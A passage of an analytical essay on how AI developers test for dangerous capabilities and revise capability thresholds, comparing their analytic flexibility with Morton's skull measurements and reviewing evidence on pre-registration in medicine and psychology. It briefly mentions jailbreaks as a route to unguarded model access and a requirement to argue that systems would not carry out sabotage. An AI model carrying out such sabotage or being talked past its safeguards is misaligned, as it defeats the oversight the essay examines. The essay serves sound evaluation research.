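Ruling out a dangerous capability saves a developer money and time. Ho and Berg note that developers may have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Such a result can also drive customers away. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everybody but has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations that need fewer restrictions must apply for Mythos. The safeguards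 presumably make Fable less useful to some biologists with harmless questions.

A developer can also benefit from finding that its model is dangerous. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists cybersecurity among the model's strengths and advertises a score of 100% on a test called ExploitBench. The system card calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed, and immediately adds that it is the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Customers can take both statements as signs that the model is powerful. A developer that wants stricter laws, or wants to keep rivals from releasing similar models freely, could also cite its own alarming results in support. These benefits don't make such a finding false. Epoch AI's index suggests that Mythos Preview was unusually good at cybersecurity, regardless of how the announcement affected Anthropic's reputation.

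The balance between these incentives shifts over time. When a model is the first to reach a threshold, the developer has to build new safeguards and perhaps delay the release. For the next model the safeguards already exist, so the developer loses little by admitting that it has reached the threshold too. Anthropic writes that in such cases it may spend less time determining whether a model has reached the threshold. A developer's verdict is therefore most open to suspicion when it concludes that a model has not reached a threshold that none of its earlier models reached either.

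In its two verdicts on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic erred on the side of caution on known weapons, where it already had the safeguards, but not on novel weapons, where a positive verdict would have been its first. It may have treated like cases differently, as Morton did with the Hindus and the Peruvians. The evidence was different, though, because experts had found specific faults that bear on novel weapons. Anthropic also restricted access to some advanced biology despite the rule-out, so it accepted part of the burden that a motivated rule-out would have avoided.

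### Flexibility, motive and the comparison with Morton

The cases above are good evidence of analytic flexibility. Reasonable testers have got very different scores from the same model, and readers often could not tell which choices led to a verdict. There is much less evidence of motive, which would have to show that developers choose differently when the result matters to them.

Most of the documented errors made models look weaker than they were, which would suit a developer hoping to rule out a dangerous capability. But weak elicitation nearly always lowers a score, whatever the tester hopes for. A team that forgets a tool, runs out of time or stops after one attempt will underestimate the model even if it hopes to find a dangerous capability. Time is often short, and Anthropic gave part of its card for Claude Opus 4.6 the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". So a consistent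 underestimate of what models can do, unlike the difference between groups of skulls that Gould alleged, may only mean that elicitation is difficult.

Developers have also published results that a wish to rule out dangerous capabilities does not explain. Google DeepMind replaced its own low score with one nearly five times as high. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. In November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement but put GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below that level. These cases weigh against a general bias towards ruling out dangerous capabilities. Individual results could still be biased, and the advertising value of a powerful model could explain some of these cases.

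A better test would compare how hard a developer tries in different settings. If a company gives its model many attempts and the best tools for the scores on its launch page, but one attempt and poor tools in its dangerous-capability tests, lack of skill cannot explain the weaker effort. Outsiders could make this comparison if developers published the same details of elicitation for both sets of results.

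The comparison with Morton holds best for the later stages of a measurement. Like Morton, developers choose between a mean and an extreme value, decide which groups to compare, and draw a much larger claim from what they measured without a rule for doing so. The comparison holds less well for taking the measurement itself, because a model, unlike a skull filled with shot, may refuse a task, and its score depends heavily on the tester's skill. A developer also employs many people who may want different results, whereas Morton was one man with a settled view.

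No public record shows a developer guessing a figure instead of calculating it, as Morton did in 1849. That may be because no developer has done this, or because outsiders see so little of the work. Researchers could still remeasure Morton's skulls more than 160 years later, but if a developer keeps its tasks, transcripts and early model snapshots private, nobody else can repeat the test.

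## How capability thresholds are worded, judged and revised

Even if outsiders could repeat a test, someone would still have to judge how much danger a given score represents. Developers do this by comparing the score with a capability threshold, which is usually expressed in words rather than as a number. Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, for example, depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Someone has to choose what score counts as significant help, and the company can later change that score or the threshold's wording. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has rewritten its thresholds several times since 2023 and published a dated log of the changes.

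### From a sentence to a score

Suppose that making a weapon takes ten steps, and that a novice gets each step right 80% of the time without a model and 90% of the time with one. If the steps are independent, the novice's chance of completing all ten is

*without the model: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11*

*with the model: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35*

Testers could accurately report either that the model improved the novice's work on single steps by an eighth or that it more than tripled the novice's chance of producing a finished weapon. The threshold's wording does not specify which measure to use.

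A developer can narrow the gap by defining its terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in footnotes to its novel-weapons threshold that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The "small number" of specialists whom the model would have to replace might be in the hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon would have to be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. These definitions make it more likely that two people who disagree about a model are disagreeing about the same thing. But nobody can run the test that the threshold describes, so the developer still has to pick a harmless task, decide how well a model must do on it, and judge how far the result carries over to a weapon.

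### If-then commitments and a precaution, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more about the models that would need them.

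The first policy also specified some tests in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. Reaching that threshold would previously have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. After the revision it led only to further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it had first set, did not need the stronger safeguards.

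In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It could no longer be confident that its newest model was below the capability threshold, though it had not shown that any model had crossed it. The burden of proof decided the outcome, since a rule of "act unless we can rule it out" leads to safeguards in that situation and a rule of "act once we have shown it" does not.

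Anthropic eased one of the ASL-3 requirements that same month. The standard no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) than through a dishonest employee. The argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company was not about to have to meet the standard.

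### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced a complete rewrite and admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

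Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Because it had adopted safeguards out of uncertainty, its case to them was weak. The ambiguity seems to have been real, since Ho and Berg had independently reached the same view of Claude Opus 4.

Competition, as well as ambiguity, was a reason for the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version turned much of this promise into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases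 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

People disagreed about whether this broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. A reader replying to the same post on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting outsiders to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, raises the question of how much the company had benefited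 from people relying on the earlier wording. Karnofsky is right about the text, but people who were told the policy was binding had some reason not to study its amendment clause.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a strong reason to hope for a rule-out, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have stopped its release. Under the new policy, the same finding mostly leads to plans, reports and outside review. This makes an honest verdict easier to reach, but also less useful for holding back a release.

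The rewrite removed a threshold that Anthropic had just found hard to judge. On 10 February, Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research, but doing so took assessments that were more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with one for replacing or dramatically speeding up whole teams of researchers. The old threshold had required Anthropic to argue that its systems would not carry out sabotage. Anthropic kept a similar requirement but tied it to a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.

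### Three rewordings in four months

The new AI research threshold referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of the people who improve them. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace at which models improve.

The two meanings differ greatly. In the policy's own example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power for training and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so models advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is a factor of 9² = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3³) in one year.

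Researchers must speed up by even more, because they also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which people and experiments matter equally:

*pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

With the same computing power, making algorithms improve *k* times as fast takes *k²* times as much labour. Cotra puts *k* between 2 and 3, which gives four to nine times the labour, and then raises the estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. In the same model, if AI doubled the researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, and in the policy's example the overall pace would rise by only about 20%. The productivity reading would therefore have set a much lower threshold, which Anthropic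 might have passed long before the other one.

The original wording fits the reading that Anthropic chose, so "clarification" fairly describes the main change. Anthropic's accounts of the update differ slightly, though. In the website notice, it denied that the update significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" meant to reflect its intent better. By July the baseline had changed as well. Progress now had to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. A record pace is usually harder to double than the average over several years.

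On 26 May Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The 2025 policy covered models that could substantially improve the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. The revised threshold covers only models that could replace rare specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz objects that this leaves out every other way a model could help. A model that let an existing team of specialists work five times faster, for instance, might not meet the threshold. But the new threshold is easier to test, for example by comparing teams with and without specialists, as in the crop disease exercise.

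Anthropic changed the AI research threshold again on 8 July. Someone had raised the possibility that AI tools could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace stayed level or fell, because other sources of progress were running out. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because a level pace might simply continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI produces still better AI at a growing rate. The threshold now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding. In February it had dropped an earlier threshold, the entry-level one, which was not easy to measure either.

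### How Anthropic and METR judged the AI research threshold

For its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic surveyed some of its staff about their use of its models, and used the answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR reviewed this part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support that claim. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

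A single answer can matter in a small survey. If none of 15 people surveyed believes that a model could do a certain job, as many as 18% of all staff could still believe it (at the usual 95% confidence level). A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if staff were poor judges of how much the model sped them up.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially well before that. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests, showed that the model could not automate such work. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. Someone who looked only at the verdict would have thought the assessment sound. Morton's readers made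 the reverse mistake when they took good measurements as support for a bad conclusion.

By August the dispute was about the possibility that METR had raised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July, and its introduction has separate sections on the two changed thresholds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported early signs of an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed that the number was so close to 2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already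 crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 offers weaker reassurance. It describes the model's ability to speed up the company's research as "in line with current trends". But the threshold concerns the trend rather than a sudden jump by one model, and a model can be in line with a trend that is twice as steep as before.

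On 5 November METR published its own, broader study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

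The geometric midpoint of METR's range is √(1.3 × 3), or just under 2, so on these figures the true acceleration is about as likely as not to exceed 2. The baseline is also debatable. If AI was already helping a good deal in 2025, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the acceleration due to AI would be greater. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes. Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence, and applying the numerical threshold took nearly as much judgement as a purely qualitative one would need.

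### The threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its next verdict in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a price range that would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion. Zinner compares three versions of one passage in the filings. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

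In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The threshold can also be met in two ways, and nobody seems to think Anthropic has met it in the first way, by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. METR (2026) had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

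The disagreement is over the second way to cross the threshold, dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study. She saw only the public version, without the redacted evidence, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz rejected the system card's conclusion because METR had just estimated a near-doubling.

An expectation is a legitimate basis for the verdict, because the July policy's condition is that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. It is also a sensible basis, because benchmark results reflect research that finished months earlier, and a company that waits for them will always act late. By November Anthropic was admitting to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

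However, an expectation is harder to check than a score. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not disclose. If progress slows next year, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic's forecast was wrong or had allowed for the slowdown.

The practical consequences are also unclear. The policy requires outside review of reports on a model past this threshold, but dramatic acceleration describes a company's pace, so it isn't obvious which model, if any, crossed the threshold on 10 November. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

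### Where other developers draw the line

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the three companies could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is "High" for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a level for AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past.

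A sustained doubling of the pace would therefore be enough for Anthropic, if its other conditions were met. It would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold standard for "Critical", though it might well count as "High". At Google DeepMind, the result would depend on how the company interpreted "substantially". When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November, its claim differed from the one Anthropic made that month, though headline writers could easily treat the two as equivalent.

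The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares with a particular year, which is easier to check and prevents gradual change from going unnoticed. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a large difference, even if the total change over three years was enormous. Anthropic compares partly with a world in which AI contributes little to research. This is closer to what it wants to know, but nobody can observe that world.

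A company can keep a baseline fixed and still change the safeguards that follow from it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are useful because OpenAI wrote them down before it needed them, but OpenAI also decides whether they have been met.

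### Learning or moving the goalposts

A company that revises its thresholds may have learned that the old ones were badly drawn, or it may be avoiding a verdict it doesn't want. But never revising them could leave a developer stuck with a rule that measures the wrong thing. The table shows how Anthropic's main revisions changed the chance that a threshold would apply.

| Date | Revision | Effect | Reason given |
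|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Ability to replicate without help no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Fewer triggers | The ability, as first defined, did not need them |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split into two levels | More triggers | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Entry-level research threshold dropped; some requirements become recommendations | Fewer research triggers, softer consequences | Ambiguity and competition |
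| April 2026 | "Double" means the pace of progress | Harder to meet than on the other reading | Readers found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold asks about replacing specialists | Probably narrower | Closer to the threat of concern |
| July 2026 | Acceleration must seem likely to increase further | Harder to meet | To capture runaway improvement |

If revisions only corrected honest mistakes, some should make a threshold easier to reach and others harder. Five of these six made it harder for a threshold to apply or softened what followed. That looks suspicious, but honest people could produce the same pattern. Developers look closely at the wording, and find the fault, when a threshold seems about to apply to a model they think harmless. They have no reason to reread a threshold that is set too high, because nothing happens. The bias then comes from when they look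 for mistakes, not from how they respond to them. Gould's misprint charge against Morton relied on the same idea, that people are slow to check a number that suits them.

Timing helps to separate the two explanations, because a revision made before anyone has relevant results cannot be a response to them. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after finding it hard to rule out, and added a condition to the AI research threshold one week before the assessment date used in its next report. The timing of both changes looks bad, but the new condition, added in July, probably made little difference to the verdict. It mainly excluded cases in which the overall pace was level or falling, and Anthropic's pace was rising. The figure of 1.97 was below 2 with or without the condition.

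The stated reason for a change is more useful if it is specific and would apply whatever the results had been. Anthropic's July explanation meets this standard because the company described a particular case and argued that it lies outside the threshold's purpose. A reader can judge that argument without knowing any test scores. "To better track the threat model of concern" is much less informative, since a company could say this about almost any change. The February argument from competition is specific, but it is a reason to promise less and is irrelevant to whether the thresholds were in the right place.

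The most useful test of a revision is whether the developer also reports the verdict under the old rule. OpenAI did this in effect with Astra, which it judged under the existing framework while planning a revision, so readers could see what the old rule required before a new one replaced it. But the summary of Anthropic's September system card gives a verdict on novel weapons only under the wording adopted in May. Anthropic kept its old measures of sequence design alongside the new ones, and it could do the same with wording. Adding the verdict under the old wording would take a sentence or two and would show readers whether the revision had changed the answer.

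Anthropic's announcement in November is evidence against the harsher reading of its record. A company determined never to meet its AI research threshold could have pointed to the uncertainty in METR's estimate and kept reporting a factor of less than 2. Instead, Anthropic relied on the part of the rule that let it act early. Its motive is hard to infer, though, because faster research may appeal to investors, a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, and since February meeting the threshold has had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had before.

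## What pre-registration prevents, and what it has achieved in other sciences

When a developer rewords a threshold after seeing test results, outsiders have to guess why. Pre-registration makes the motive less important, because people who fix their choices before testing cannot fit them to the results. Medical researchers have registered many of their clinical trials since about 2000, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well it works.

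### How a choice of analyses produces false findings

By convention, scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. An analyst who runs one test where there is no real effect therefore has a 5% chance of a false finding. If the analyst runs *k* independent tests and reports any that comes out significant, the chance is

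*1 − 0.95ᵏ*

or 40% for ten tests. The same freedom helps somebody who hopes to find nothing, as a developer might when testing for a dangerous capability. Suppose that a real effect exists and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one test misses it, and so provides a reassuring result to report, is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false finding | Chance of at least one miss |
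|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

Real analyses are rarely independent. Different health measures from the same patients tend to rise and fall together, and two ways of averaging the same skulls use the same readings. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated an analyst who tries up to ten outcome measures until one is significant, a form of p-hacking. With ten uncorrelated measures, about 40% of the simulated studies gave a false finding, as the formula predicts. The rate was lower when the measures were correlated, so the formula tends to overstate the risk of a false finding for a given number of analyses. Larger samples did not reduce the rate. But the number of analyses grows quickly, since three outcomes, two rules for excluding data and two kinds of average already make twelve.

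If readers knew that a researcher had run ten tests, they could demand stronger evidence from each. A cut-off of 0.5% per test would bring the overall chance of a false finding back to about 5%. But a published paper may show only one analysis, so readers can't tell how many others the researcher ran.

An analyst can have this problem without running any extra tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care or about the military. The researcher could explain the expected pattern if it appeared only among men, by saying that men are more ideological, or only among women, by saying that women may be more sensitive to context. After looking at the data, the researcher tests only the more promising group and can honestly report a single analysis, but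 would have picked the other group if the data had been different. The chance of a false finding is then 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, just as if the researcher had tested both.

### Plans, registered reports and blind analysis

The simplest form of pre-registration is a plan filed in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, created under a 1997 US law. Usually nobody has to approve the plan, and the researchers can still decide not to publish a disappointing result.

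A registered report goes further than an ordinary pre-registered plan. Reviewers for a journal judge the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and according to *Practical routes to preregistration* more than 300 journals have since adopted it. The researchers may make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, though they can add exploratory analyses at the end. They have less freedom than with an ordinary plan, and less motive to misuse it, since they don't need a positive result to get published.

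In blind analysis, researchers choose how to analyze their data while the results are hidden from them. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of it in 2015. According to Stanford News (2015), a computer alters the data so that scientists cannot see their results until the analysis is mostly complete. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that the method needs at least two parties, a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who works on the disguised version. In a drug trial, the manager could shuffle the labels showing who took the drug. The analyst could still see missing values and odd readings and decide how to handle them, but could not see whether the drug worked.

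Blinding is most useful when a plan turns out to be wrong. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, the analyst found that the registered plan contradicted itself and corrected it while the data were still disguised. He didn't yet know the result, so he could not have chosen the correction to suit it. Without blinding, readers would have had to trust that he hadn't.

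*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* describes an experiment in which 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. The 59 teams that used blinding departed from their plans less often, and on fewer points, than the 61 that pre-registered. The two methods took about the same time. The experiment compared how closely teams kept to their plans, but not how good those plans were.

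### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015; this is Robert Kaplan, not the Kaplan who wrote about Gould). It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

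Registration required the later investigators to name their main outcome in advance. The strongest reason to think this made a difference is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the later trials could have reported success, much as the earlier ones did.

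But since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used a placebo for comparison about as often before (60%) as after (64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute also helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow conclusions about cause.

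The outcomes that trials measured also changed. Judging by the main outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials relied on indirect measures such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, but only 4 of the 25 later trials did. The other trials counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Among these, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. The change of outcome therefore does not explain the drop, though these numbers are small.

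### Positive results in psychology and economics

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in the field. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. Even if all their hypotheses had been true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would have supported only about 80% of them. Either researchers were p-hacking or many negative results went unpublished, and probably both. Registered reports guard against both, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from the fixed plan and how much from the promise to publish. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which would lower the 44% figure even if they reported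 their results no more honestly.

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found no such difference for ordinary pre-registration. It matched each of 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for pre-registration with an unregistered study on a similar topic from the same year. The proportion of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 people, against 116) and more often used a calculation to justify their sample size.

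This result weighs against the idea that depositing a plan is enough, but it has problems of its own. Van den Akker and colleagues could only look at published papers, so a registered study that failed and stayed in a drawer doesn't appear. They also counted every hypothesis in a paper, whereas Scheel and colleagues counted the first, which may be part of the reason why their unregistered papers scored 68% rather than 96%. And researchers decide for themselves whether to register, so the two groups may differ in care, seniority or much else. (Van den Akker and colleagues departed from their own registered plan by leaving out hypotheses that predicted no effect. They disclosed this and showed that it made no difference.)

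Vague plans may be part of the explanation. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration by itself reduced p-hacking, and noted that many registrations had too little detail to restrict anybody. Where researchers had also written a detailed analysis plan, the pattern of results was consistent with less p-hacking. Economists who write detailed plans may be more careful to begin with, but the finding is also what one would expect, because a plan to "compare the groups" leaves nearly all the analyses open.

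*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* recounts a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity, although some researchers worry that fixed plans make science dull.

### When researchers depart from their plans

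A plan prevents little if its authors ignore it and nobody checks. For six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared every trial published in five leading medical journals with its registered outcomes (*COMPare*, 2019). They counted a changed outcome as correct if the trial's authors had declared the change, but 58 of the 67 trials still had discrepancies. The trials' authors had correctly reported 76% of the registered main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

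Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected all they received. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which helps explain why reviewers seldom do it.

An undeclared change is not proof of bias, because authors may forget an outcome or run out of space. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined whether switching outcomes affected significance. Switching had favoured significant results in half the trials, and the reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher.

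Psychologists have done no better at following their plans or disclosing departures from them. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first papers in *Psychological Science* to carry a pre-registration badge. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not identify the final version or basic details were missing. Of the other 27 studies, 2 followed the plan, 1 disclosed every departure, and 24 had at least one departure that they did not fully disclose.

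Some departures were trivial, such as one team's disclosure that it had mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80. But the most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies), where analytic flexibility does the most harm. Claesen and colleagues could identify these changes only because the plans were public. If a study had not been registered, nobody could have told which exclusions the researchers had thought of before seeing the data.

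### Registration and weak theory

Critics object that the reform treats a symptom. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology could be repeated, the field might only pile up unconnected results, because psychologists aim to publish rather than to solve problems. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that strictly enforcing a plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis, and that registration is neither necessary for sound statistics nor enough to guarantee them.

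In a 2011 paper on extrasensory perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could guess, better than chance, where an erotic picture was about to appear on a screen. Bem said he had chosen this hypothesis beforehand, and Gelman and Loken had no reason to disbelieve him. But they pointed out that the theory could also have explained a worse-than-chance result, since arousal might interfere with precognition. A registered plan would have fixed which of these results counted as success, though it could not have made precognition any more plausible.

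*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives the usual reply, that registration makes a test more severe and that a successful prediction counts for more when the registered claim is more specific and falsifiable. This is right, but much of the objection still stands, because researchers need a good theory to make a specific prediction. Registration can at least reveal that they lack one before they spend money on data, if they try to write down what result would count against their theory and cannot think of any.

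### A plan for models that do not exist yet

A plan protects against hindsight only if researchers write it before seeing the data, which is difficult to ensure with AI models. Anyone with access to a released model can try a hundred prompts in an afternoon, register the best one and then run a study whose result they have already seen. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle their method on existing models, register it, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

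Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, a model judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before capable chatbots were publicly released. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten less. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the answer should have been the second day about half the time. The researchers prepared eleven combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

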